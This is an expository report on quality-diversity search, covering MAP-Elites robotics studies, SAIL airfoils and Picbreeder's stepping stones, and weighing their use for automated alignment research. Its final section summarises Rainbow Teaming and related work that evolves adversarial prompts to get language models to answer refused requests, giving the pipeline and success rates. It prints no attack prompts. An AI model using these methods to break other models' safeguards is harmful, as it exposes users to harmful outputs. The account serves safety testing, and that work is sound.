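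An archive can also lack a solution that the robot later needs. Cully and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm recovered in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs under the other two, because the archive didn't contain the behaviours it needed. They attributed this mainly to the descriptor, which recorded only the gripper's final position.

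For the walking robot, the choice of descriptor mattered surprisingly little. After 17 trials, ten alternatives, such as the energy each leg used or the tilt of the body, gave speeds at most about 17 per cent lower than the original descriptor's. Descriptors made of six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave speeds only 4 per cent lower. Even these random descriptors relied on knowledge of walking, because people who understood it had written the list and every item measured something about how the robot moved, so the results don't show that any descriptor would work.

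### The same budget for an objective-only search

Mouret and Clune ran the kind of comparison that the damage experiment lacked, giving MAP-Elites and the competing algorithms equal numbers of evaluations. In their first experiment, they also saved the best solution that each competing algorithm happened to find in each cell.

That experiment evolved small neural networks to classify eight-pixel images by whether both halves contained an object. The score was the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. The features were the network's total connection cost and its modularity, or how far it divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat an objective-only evolutionary algorithm on both the best single network and coverage. It also beat random sampling and a version of novelty search in which solutions compete with their neighbours. Mouret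 and Clune attribute the better single network to deception in the task and the objective-only algorithm's lack of pressure for diversity.

The paper's main text gives the number of evaluations as 10,000, but its list of settings gives 10,000 batches of 2,000, or about 20 million evaluations. The larger figure must be right, since 10,000 evaluations could fill less than 4 per cent of the grid's 262,144 cells.

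The result was different when they evolved the bodies of soft robots, built from up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. The score was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds, and the features were the share of bone and the share of the space filled. After about 1.4 million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled far more of the grid than either an objective-only algorithm or one that also rewarded diversity, but its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. In the cells the other two algorithms filled, their robots also came closer to the best known scores than those from MAP-Elites, probably because MAP-Elites spread its evaluations over thousands of cells while the others concentrated on a few. With only five to eight finished runs per method, the experiment could have missed a real difference in top speed, and Mouret and Clune call all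 their data preliminary.

The archive of soft robots also helped people notice a proxy error. A narrow strip of unusually fast robots, filling about 7 per cent of the space, stood out from its neighbours on the map. All of these robots were sheets one cube thick, and Mouret and Clune attributed their speed to a quirk of the simulator. The archive did not correct the error, and the sheets kept their cells in it.

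### Modular robots and new terrain

*MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest later test. The robots have up to 20 modules, some with a motor and some rigid, and the search has to design the body and its movements together. This is difficult because adding a module can ruin a gait that suited the old body. An algorithm that optimizes only the score therefore tends to settle on one body early and then tune only its movements.

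The study compared MAP-Elites with an objective-only algorithm and a multi-objective one that rewarded both distance travelled and differences in body. The descriptor was the number of modules of each type. After its mutation settings were tuned, each algorithm ran 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run. MAP-Elites produced the best single robot by a statistically significant margin, and it was the only algorithm that consistently found solutions for every combination of modules.

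This advantage depended on how MAP-Elites picked parents. An earlier study by the same group had found no difference between the three algorithms. In the new study, the researchers stopped choosing parents uniformly at random and instead favored robots with high "curiosity", a score kept for each stored robot that rises by 1 when one of its offspring enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when one doesn't. Evidently, the search in this problem needed both an archive and a way to focus on the parts of it that were still producing improvements.

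The researchers then moved the final populations to two harder terrains, one with a wall beyond a raised platform and one with rings of rising walls, and continued each search for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites again did best on both. But when all three algorithms started from the MAP-Elites population, the differences between them disappeared. This is good evidence that the repertoire itself is valuable, since an ordinary optimizer did just as well when it started from the same varied bodies. It also suggests that researchers could save computation by running one broad search, then greedy ones whenever the conditions change.

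To find out why MAP-Elites did better, Nordmoen and colleagues traced the ancestors of the robots in each population and placed them on the grid. The objective-only robots had by far the most ancestors, but most of these shared a few body types. The ancestors of the MAP-Elites robots covered much more of the grid. A linear model using only the ancestry's coverage and QD-score accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the best distance travelled.

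That figure is weaker evidence for stepping stones than it appears. The QD-score of an ancestry adds up the ancestors' scores, and a fast robot usually has fast parents, so part of the correlation is built in. Drawing parents from all over a grid will also produce mixed ancestries whether or not the mixing helps. A better test would be to prevent lineages from moving between body types and check whether the best robot gets worse.

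### When one evaluation takes hours

Simulating a few seconds of walking takes very little computing time, but simulating the airflow around a wing can take hours. At one hour per evaluation, the 40 million evaluations behind the walking robot's archive would take one computer more than 4,500 years. In *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017) avoided this problem when designing airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, by running MAP-Elites mostly on predictions instead of simulations.

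The SAIL method begins by simulating a small set of designs and fitting a model that predicts the performance of any other design, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. MAP-Elites then fills a grid with the designs that look most worth testing because their predicted performance, uncertainty or both are high. SAIL simulates a few of these, taken from cells spread evenly over the grid, and refits the model. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out, then runs MAP-Elites a final time on the predictions alone to find the design with the best predicted performance in each cell.

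SAIL found better airfoils than plain MAP-Elites in every cell, with several orders of magnitude fewer simulations. Gaier and colleagues also compared it with CMA-ES, a strong objective-only optimizer, which they ran separately for each cell. CMA-ES needed as many simulations to find a near-optimal design in one cell as SAIL needed to find designs of similar quality in every cell. The map held hundreds of designs, so SAIL needs hundreds of times fewer simulations to produce the whole map, but no fewer if someone wants only a single airfoil.

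There was demand for the whole map. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018), which extended the method to three-dimensional shapes, cites interviews by the software company Autodesk with engineers, designers and architects. They used optimization tools mostly at the start of a project, to explore what was possible, and less often at the end, to perfect a design.

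SAIL needs designs that a model can compare numerically. An airfoil can be described by a few parameters, using a scheme that engineers had refined through long experience, and small changes to the parameters usually change the drag only slightly. Alignment methods are programs and data sets, and a one-line change can make training collapse. A model fitted to 50 scored methods might predict the next method's score poorly.

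### What an archive needs in order to pay

The researchers in these studies could name a few features that mattered and knew the limits of each. For example, a leg touches the ground between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, and a robot of 20 modules has at most 20 of any type. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) points out that grid archives depend on such knowledge and can perform poorly when the limits are wrong. A neural network can instead learn the features from recordings of what the solutions do, and the archive can be sorted again as the network improves. But the network needs examples to learn from, and a search that scores 150 alignment methods supplies only 150.

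In most of the successes, the whole repertoire was also useful, because a robot was damaged, the terrain was new, or a designer had to choose between options. The results for finding a single better solution are more mixed. MAP-Elites beat objective-only search on the small neural networks and in the second study of modular robots, and tied with it on the soft robots and in the first modular study. These results are encouraging, but all four comparisons had budgets that alignment research has not approached.

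| Search | Cells in the grid | Evaluations per run | Evaluations per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking gaits | 15,625 | 40 million | 2,560 |
| Small neural networks | 262,144 | about 20 million | 76 |
| Soft robots | 16,384 | about 1.4 million | 88 |
| Modular robots | about 200 | 100,000 | about 500 |
| Real soft arm | 64 | 420 or 640 | 7 or 10 |
| Alignment methods, one fault | no grid | about 150 | none |

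The largest AAR study, by Chen and colleagues, scored roughly 1,600 methods. The walking robot's archive took 40 million evaluations, 25,000 times as many, and the real gap is wider because the 1,600 methods were divided among ten faults. At half an hour of training per method, a hundred graphics processors would need about three weeks for the modular-robot study's 100,000 evaluations and about 23 years for the walking robot's 40 million. These estimates exclude the benchmarks and the cost of running the agents.

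The real soft arm is the only case in the table with a budget close to that of an AAR team. Mouret and Clune ran every test on the physical arm, and their paper gives the number of tests as 640 in one place and 420 in another. MAP-Elites found higher positions for the arm's tip than random sampling or a systematic grid of settings. But each solution was just three joint angles, the data were too preliminary for statistics, and the experiment did not include an objective-only search.

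Counting evaluations exaggerates the difference in one respect. The program that altered the walking robot's controllers changed numbers at random, and many of its 40 million attempts produced exact copies or gaits that made the robot fall over. A language model that reads a method's code and training logs before changing anything should waste far fewer attempts, so an archive of alignment methods might need only a small fraction as many evaluations. However, better changes would also improve a greedy search, and the model may reach a distant idea without a stored stepping stone.

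## Picbreeder and the evidence on stepping stones

A search that maintains an archive makes fewer attempts to improve its best method than a greedy search would. The usual justification is that some of the stored solutions will be stepping stones to better ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures with no common target. Some of its most striking images descended from images that looked nothing like them. When researchers later used the same software to run an automated search with six of the site's images as targets, it mostly failed to produce them.

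### Breeding pictures

Each Picbreeder user saw 15 images and picked one or more that appealed. The software altered copies of these to make the next 15. A satisfied user could publish an image, and anyone else could then continue from it, which the site called branching. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, often too few to produce anything interesting. Branching let other people continue the work after that point. They counted over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000 generations, but acknowledge that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything and that the results did not match the work of expert designers.

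A small neural network draws each image. It takes the position of a pixel, $x$ across and $y$ up from the centre, and returns the pixel's brightness. The network is built from simple functions, as in this invented example:

$$v(x,y) = \sin\left(4y + 3e^{-x^2}\right)$$

The two halves of the picture mirror each other because $e^{-x^2}$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so changing the 3 to a 2 alters both halves in the same way. NEAT, the algorithm used in the maze experiments, evolves these networks, starting with about five connections.

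In 2007 Kenneth Stanley, whose group built Picbreeder, saw an image of an alien evolve into a race car (Quanta Magazine, 2019). According to his slides for a 2014 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, another user had evolved an alien face, and Stanley was breeding from it to get more alien faces when the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. The site's best-known image, a skull, took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

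### The same images as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images, including the skull, and ran NEAT with each one as the target. They reused the site's own code, replacing the human chooser with a score for resemblance. For each feature of the picture (the brightness of a pixel, or the difference between neighbouring pixels), they compared the candidate's value $c$ with the target's value $t$:

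$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}, \qquad f = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c_i,t_i)\right)^2$$

A candidate off by 0.1 on every feature scores 0.85, and one off by 0.2 scores 0.60. A run succeeded if it passed 0.75. Each target got 20 runs of 30,000 generations each, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

| Target | Runs that succeeded, out of 20 | Average generations in those runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections in those runs | Connections on Picbreeder |
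|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | none | 5 | none | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | none | 90 | none | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | none | 74 | none | 57 |

The score itself was usable, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simplest image and let the search adjust only the five connection strengths. They blame the earlier failures on deception, because the first ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye and any score for resemblance would reject them. They think a more accurate measure of resemblance would make matters worse. They also argue that the successful networks were so large because a target encourages piecemeal solutions, in which a separate piece of the network produces each small patch of the picture.

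The unsuccessful networks stopped growing long before they reached the size at which a person had succeeded. In the ten skull runs that the paper illustrates, the final networks had only 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. The butterfly runs ended with 23 to 34, against 75 in the original. This early stop is consistent with deception, since a new connection survives only if it soon improves the resemblance, but it could also mean that NEAT's settings were poor for an automated search of this length. Woolley and Stanley report that moderate changes to those settings gave similar results.

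### The argument, premise by premise

Stanley and Joel Lehman turned these observations into a general thesis in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). It can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. A search can reach an ambitious goal only through intermediate solutions.
2. Most of these do not resemble the goal, so a score for closeness to the goal ranks them low.
3. A search that selects by that score discards them.
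4. A search that keeps whatever is new or interesting keeps enough of them to go on making discoveries.

The conclusion is that people make ambitious discoveries more readily when they are not aiming for them. Stanley makes a stronger claim in his slides, that "You can only find things by not looking for them".

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that a search will make discoveries, not that it will make any particular one. Woolley and Stanley accept this and propose judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting images, since nobody should expect it to produce the skull twice. That standard suits Picbreeder better than it suits a team that needs to fix a specific problem, such as sycophancy.

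The second premise, that stepping stones rarely resemble the goal, relies heavily on hindsight. Stanley's slides show unlikely ancestors for a teapot, a penguin, a lamp and several other top images. But every lineage on the site goes back to a simple pattern from a tiny network, so every recognizable image has ancestors that don't look like it. A fairer test would check whether each ancestor of a finished image resembled that image more than its 14 siblings did. If the ancestors usually did, a search for resemblance would have chosen them too, and the premise would be false for that image. If they ranked no higher than their siblings, the premise would hold.

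Hindsight also affects the comparison of effort. The skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 in all, while each automated run bred 4.5 million. The 1,110 figure excludes everything users bred that led nowhere. All Picbreeder users together had bred about 2.1 million images by 2011, still fewer than one run. But any recognizable picture counted as a success for them, while the automated search had to produce one specific picture that someone else had chosen.

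Pictures are an unusual domain too. Every network draws something, a person can judge the result at a glance, and people readily see faces and animals in vague shapes. An altered training method may not run at all, and judging it takes longer. Woolley and Stanley also scored pictures by their resemblance to a target picture, whereas most searches score performance. A robot that walks two metres gets some credit for distance even if it moves quite unlike one that walks ten. Performance scores can be deceptive, as the mazes showed, but the picture experiment doesn't show how often they are.

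The people choosing images may also have had objectives. Stanley wanted more alien faces, then dropped that goal when something better turned up. Woolley and Stanley concede that individual users sometimes had objectives and claim only that the site as a whole had none. They add that people who set out to evolve the skull again find it virtually impossible, so human foresight can't explain the discoveries. This is a good argument that users didn't plan their discoveries, but it doesn't rule out that a shared taste for symmetry and recognizable objects accounted for much of what they found. Picbreeder is therefore at least as good evidence for search by many people with different, changeable goals as for search without goals.

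### Better searches for a known target

If Woolley and Stanley are right about the cause, a search that keeps a variety of images should do better even when it has a target image. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tested this in a two-page paper, *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* They returned to recreating user-evolved images and found that quality-diversity search "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching them. This is some of the most direct evidence that an archive can supply stepping stones to a chosen goal. It also counts against the strong form of the thesis, because the successful search was aimed at the target image throughout. However, Boldi and Spector point out that the objective-based search used only a single similarity score. Scoring parts of the image separately might have narrowed the gap, as it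 did in the mazes.

Changing how networks are scored and altered can also improve the search. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney used five targets, four of them from Picbreeder, with 40 runs per method. They replaced pixel matching with a neural network's estimate of how similar two pictures look to a person. After each change to the wiring, they tuned the connection strengths by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every strength in the direction that most improves the score. They also gave the networks extra wave-like inputs for drawing fine detail.

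Ordinary NEAT reached an average similarity of 0.44 with the new score. Adding gradient descent raised this to 0.62, and adding the extra inputs as well raised it to 0.71. Gradient descent uses far more computation, so Dean and Cheney also let ordinary NEAT run until it had evaluated its networks about as many times, and it reached 0.50. The full method's images were as varied as those from ordinary NEAT.

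This result counts against the claim that better measures of resemblance make the search worse. It doesn't refute the claim, because 0.71 is well short of a perfect match, the dolphin remained hard for every version, and the same similarity estimate was used to guide the search and to score the outcome. But much of what looked like a problem with objectives evidently came from random changes to connection strengths.

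Gradient descent can even reproduce the skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the evolved skull's network into regular layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones and trained it to match the picture. The result looks identical to the original, but the same training failed on the network's original wiring. So a search with an objective can reach the skull if it starts with the finished picture and a suitable network, but people searching for an unknown alignment method have neither.

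### Tracing ancestry

Most of this debate depends on which solutions count as stepping stones. In their study of modular robots, Nordmoen and colleagues counted every ancestor of a final solution. The same can be done for pictures in Picbreeder, because its records link each published image to the one its creator branched from. This definition is easy to apply but includes ancestors that made no difference.

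Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, narrow it with a measure from network theory. They turn the history of a search into a map, in which the points are places the search visited and the links are moves between them. A stepping stone is then a point with high betweenness centrality, whose standard formula is

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

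where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$ and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Suppose that two early solutions, P and Q, both lead to M, and that M leads to two good solutions, R and S. All four journeys from an early solution to a good one go through M, so M scores 4 and every other point scores 0. Counting ancestors would have made P, Q and M equally important to R.

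Nadizar and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a genetic algorithm on a robot navigation task, using polynomials, neural networks and symbolic formulas as controllers. They found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites, especially with more "direct" and "local" representations. In a local representation, a small change to what the search stores makes a small change to what the solution does. Training code often lacks this property, so the finding is less encouraging for a search for alignment methods.

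High centrality doesn't prove that a solution was necessary, since the search might have found another route without it. The decisive experiment would be to delete the supposed stepping stone, rerun the search from that point many times, and see whether the final result gets worse. If the result rarely got worse, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, even if the ancestors looked strange.

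A search that rewards variety can also lose its stepping stones. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) gives an example in which a search must drop one of four solutions. The search rescales score and novelty from 0 to 1 and adds them. It measures novelty as in the mazes, but with two neighbours instead of 15.

| Solution | Descriptor | Score | Total with D at 21 | Total with D at 22 |
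|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 (dropped) |
| B | 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 0.91 (dropped) | 0.99 |
| D | 21 or 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With D at 21, the search drops C, which is nearly a copy of B. If D moves one step further out, the search drops A instead, although A is alone at the other end of the range. MAP-Elites avoids this fault because solutions compete only within their own cell. But it relies on the assumption, which Meyerson and Miikkulainen also make, that a useful stepping stone is the best of its kind. It would discard an ancestor that was odd and worse than its cell's occupant, whereas a Picbreeder user could keep one.

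### AI agents as the breeders

Replacing Picbreeder's human users with AI agents allows experiments that the original site could not support. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Sakana AI, MIT and New York University, rebuilt Picbreeder for models that can read both images and text. In each session, an agent looked at 100 images from the shared archive and chose one to branch from, or started from scratch. It then bred images for 20 generations and published one. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting.

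Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes the agents as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. However, their instructions included the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users never received this broad goal, so the experiment tests loosely directed search.

The researchers measured each archive in four ways. Recall is how well its images match 1,824 everyday nouns. Visual coverage is how widely the images are spread out, and semantic coverage is the same measure for one-sentence captions of them. Tree balance is near 0 when most images descend through a few lines and 1 when every branching divides its descendants evenly. In the last two experiments in the table, each session began with a personality, such as a liking for whirlpools or a habit of acting like a bored teenager, drawn from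 a pool that another model had written.

| Who chose | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Agents without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

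Without personalities, the agents produced archives that were hardly more varied than those produced by chance and were filled with dozens of near-copies of a fox or a fishbone. The agents kept branching from the same few images. Earle and colleagues tried to prevent this by making some choices within a session random. When a quarter were random, semantic coverage rose to 0.717 with no loss of recall, but tree balance reached only 0.249. Balance was still only 0.275 when every choice within a session was random. It reached 0.540 only when the image to branch from was also chosen at random.

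The narrowing therefore happened mainly when agents chose a parent from the archive. This means that a shared archive is not enough to keep automated research varied if the agents may pick from it freely. The AARs of Chen and colleagues choose parents themselves, whereas in MAP-Elites the algorithm does, and this may be one reason a team of AARs can converge on a single method.

More memory did not reliably help. Agents that saw one earlier step of their session did better than those that saw none, but agents that saw ten produced a huge number of near-identical images of soda cans from above. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms.

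Personalities helped, but only in large numbers. With ten personalities, agents tended to occupy separate territories. One that was looking for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent was unlikely to find its own favourites among the 100 images on offer and probably had to start from somebody else's. Earle and colleagues suggest that this difficulty produces variety, though they haven't tested the explanation. In this report's terms, the personalities are closest to diverse seeding, renewed at the start of every session.

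The agents with 1,000 personalities had slightly higher semantic coverage than the human archive, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Dense, unreadable patterns made up 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' images and had by far the highest semantic coverage. The researchers liken these patterns to adversarial images, which cause a neural network to detect things that aren't there. A model wrote the captions, so part of the measured variety may come from captioning errors. This is proxy error in a measure of diversity, and it could also affect an archive that sorts alignment methods by a language model's descriptions of them.

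People also seem to take larger steps than agents. Earle and colleagues compare a human lineage that goes from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car with an agent lineage that goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. This is suggestive, but it is only one pair of lineages, and it shows only published images. Agents had to publish after exactly 20 generations, whereas human sessions ranged from 1 generation to 765, so a large human step may sometimes reflect more generations of breeding. Sakana AI thinks people are better at noticing a lucky accident, refining it and then leaping to something else, while agents also notice interesting patterns but tend to get stuck on them.

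### Two skulls with the same face

Kumar and colleagues trained their copy of the skull to compare its inner workings with the original's. They changed one connection strength at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, single connections controlled recognizable features. One opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the trained copy, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way and almost always broke its symmetry. The evolved network computes the two sides together, like the formula with $e^{-x^2}$ above, while the copy builds them separately and combines them only at the end. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large AI models have the same fault.

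Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull that their agents had evolved. The image changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, so it was less fractured than the trained copy. But no single connection controlled anything as clear as a mouth or an eye. They tested only one such network, and its picture was cruder than the skull that people had evolved.

Neither study shows that the lack of a target caused the difference. The evolved skulls grew from tiny networks through random changes, while the trained copy had a fixed network and learned by gradient descent. Earle and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The obvious control would be a skull that NEAT evolved towards a target, but Woolley and Stanley failed in all 20 attempts to make one. They did evolve 11 crescents this way. Changing the connections in those crescents' networks one at a time, and comparing the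 results with the original crescent's, would show what effect a target has when the algorithm stays the same.

If the difference is real, it shows a limit of archives as well as of targets. The evolved skull and its trained copy produce the same picture, so they would get the same score and fall into the same cell. MAP-Elites would not favor either, even though one is clearly the better parent. The curiosity score that Nordmoen and colleagues used partly solves this by rating parents by their offspring, but it needs several offspring per parent to distinguish them.

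## Rainbow Teaming: quality-diversity search for a model's safety failures

The most direct established use of quality-diversity search in AI safety is to find failures rather than fixes. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. With a language model, this mostly means writing adversarial prompts, which get the model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) uses a MAP-Elites archive to search for these prompts. An attacker that only maximizes a score tends to return many versions of one trick, and developers need to know about the others too.

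### A grid of failures

The grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. Besides the target model under attack, the search uses a language model that rewrites prompts (the mutator) and another that compares the results (the judge). Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The program draws a parent prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
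2. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style.
3. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. The judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt behind the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before writing the prompt, so it can target low-scoring cells, whereas the program in the robot experiments measured a gait and then looked up its cell. With the settings that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a cell scoring 0.4 is about 150 times as likely to be chosen next as one scoring 0.9. But the resulting prompt may not belong in the chosen cell. One of the team's two success measures checks that the answer falls under the right risk category, but neither checks the attack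 style.

The wording filter in step 3 is important for keeping the prompts diverse. Without it, the share of successful prompts rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but a measure of shared wording within the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had copied a few effective prompts into many cells with the topic changed. Coverage doesn't reflect this copying, because it measures only how many cells are filled.

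GPT-4 classed about 92 per cent of the prompts stored after 2,000 rounds as successful against two of Meta's small Llama chat models, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now old. The paper gives both 16 and 32 as the number of prompts per round, so a run tried at least 32,000 prompts, or 320 per cell. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4's labels matched those of human raters 81 per cent of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 83 per cent.

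Two controls tested whether stored prompts served as stepping stones. One wrote every prompt from scratch, without using the archive. The other kept the archive but let each prompt descend only from the previous occupant of its own cell. Both did worse than the full method. The study of modular robots lacked a control like the second, which stops lineages from moving between cells. Its result shows that such moves raise the success rate across the whole grid, but not that they lead to a better single attack.

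Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack on one chosen request. On 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, Rainbow Teaming had 66 successful prompts and PAIR had 14 according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. According to the benchmark's own classifier, they had eight and one. Rainbow Teaming did better on both measures, but the number of failures evidently depends on the classifier. The budgets were also unequal, since PAIR used 2,000 prompts in total, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 were those kept from a longer search.

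### Training on the archive

The team then used the archives to make Llama 2 7B safer. They ran the search against it 15 times, had a larger model write refusals to the prompts from 12 of the archives, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on those prompts and refusals. On prompts from the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

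But a new run of Rainbow Teaming against the fine-tuned model reached an attack success rate of 39 per cent. The held-out prompts resembled the training data because both came from the same search against the original model, whereas a new search could look for failures the training had missed. Fine-tuning on refusals is an alignment method, and scoring it only on the held-out prompts would have made the problem look almost solved.

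### Language models as judges of quality and kind

Earlier quality-diversity searches needed scores and features that a program could compute, such as a robot's speed or the time each leg spends on the ground. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) got both from a language model, so designers could define a feature by writing a question. In one experiment, the search evolved short stories about a spy and a politician. The program asked the model whether a text was a good story on that topic and used the probability of "yes" as the score. It then asked whether the story was romance or horror and used the probabilities of the two answers as the descriptor.

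A bad text can get a high score from a scorer of this kind. *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes an early version of the project that evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard*. A language model judged how positive each review was, and each review was scored on its similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'", as measured by a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. By iteration 500, one of the most positive cells contained the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard.", which closely matched the phrase but didn't review the film. It stayed in the archive because nothing else in that cell scored higher.

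Asking a model for a yes-or-no answer reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Bradley and colleagues found that the model's scores mostly matched human opinion, but less so for texts scoring above 0.995, which are the ones an archive is most likely to keep. By the model's scores, the archive search clearly beat every alternative, including one that optimized quality alone. Human raters saw much less difference. On a QD-score based on human ratings, the archive search got 0.772 and repeated sampling from one fixed prompt got 0.767. The raters gave the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher marks for quality.

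An archive may add little if its cells have names and the model can fill them on request. In an experiment with poems, GPT-4 got about the same QD-score whether it rewrote stored poems into a randomly chosen genre and tone or wrote a new poem for each random choice. Rainbow Teaming's controls suggest that an archive helps more when a cell is hard to fill.

Rainbow Teaming partly prevents the search from gaming its scorer by having the judge compare two answers instead of rating one. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that instead kept whichever prompt Llama Guard scored higher. This version produced more successes by Llama Guard's count but fewer by GPT-4's, a clear case of proxy error. Its scores also soon reached their maximum, after which almost no new prompt could replace a stored one. Comparisons have no such maximum, although they still depend on the judge. In a separate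 test on cybersecurity, an automatic classifier classified every stored prompt as a success, while human experts accepted 80 to 94 per cent.

Judging whether two texts differ in kind may be harder still. *QD-Rec* (2026), on evolving recommendations, uses a language model to decide whether an entry is new enough to store. The archive grew throughout the run, but its measured diversity barely changed after about 100 evaluations. The paper attributes this to later entries being distinct ideas within a region already covered, but the model may instead have been admitting rewordings of earlier entries.

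The choice of similarity measure can greatly change how prompts are grouped. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped 3,139 prompts in two ways. The first method linked prompts with similar numerical representations, and the second linked prompts that a language model judged to imply each other. Both methods put prompts in the same group if a chain of links connected them. In the second, chains of doubtful links joined unrelated prompts into one huge group, so 80.6 per cent of the grouped prompts were off their group's topic, compared with 1.7 per cent in the first.

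### Comparisons with attackers that only climb

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) included a matched comparison with an objective-only search, which Samvelyan and colleagues had not done. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained small language models to write attacks, assigned each model a share of the attack styles, and rewarded it for attacks that were both harmful and of the requested kind. A MAP-Elites grid stored past attacks for reuse in training. They compared this method with two others. The first was REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they used to optimize only for harmfulness, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The second was GFlowNets, which is designed to produce attacks in proportion to their reward and so keeps more variety. All three methods had the same number of evaluations and training steps, and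 each was run three times.

| Target model | REINFORCE: coverage, QD-score | GFlowNets: coverage, QD-score | Quality-diversity: coverage, QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58%, 64.4 | 81%, 89.0 | 97%, 101.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60%, 68.9 | 75%, 73.4 | 99%, 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66%, 80.3 | 79%, 97.3 | 97%, 129.6 |

Training on reward alone narrowed the attacks. Before REINFORCE training, the model had covered 60, 69 and 73 per cent of the grid on the three targets. The quality-diversity attackers covered nearly all of it. Their average strength per filled cell (QD-score divided by coverage) was about 6 per cent lower than REINFORCE's on Llama and 16 per cent lower on Gemma, but 10 per cent higher on Qwen. Wang and colleagues did not compare the best single attacks, because one success is enough to bring the best-attack score close to its maximum.

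Part of the gain also came from naming the categories. Before any reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned to write attacks for a stated risk and style covered 75 to 83 per cent of the grid. The competing methods had no information about which categories the evaluation would use.

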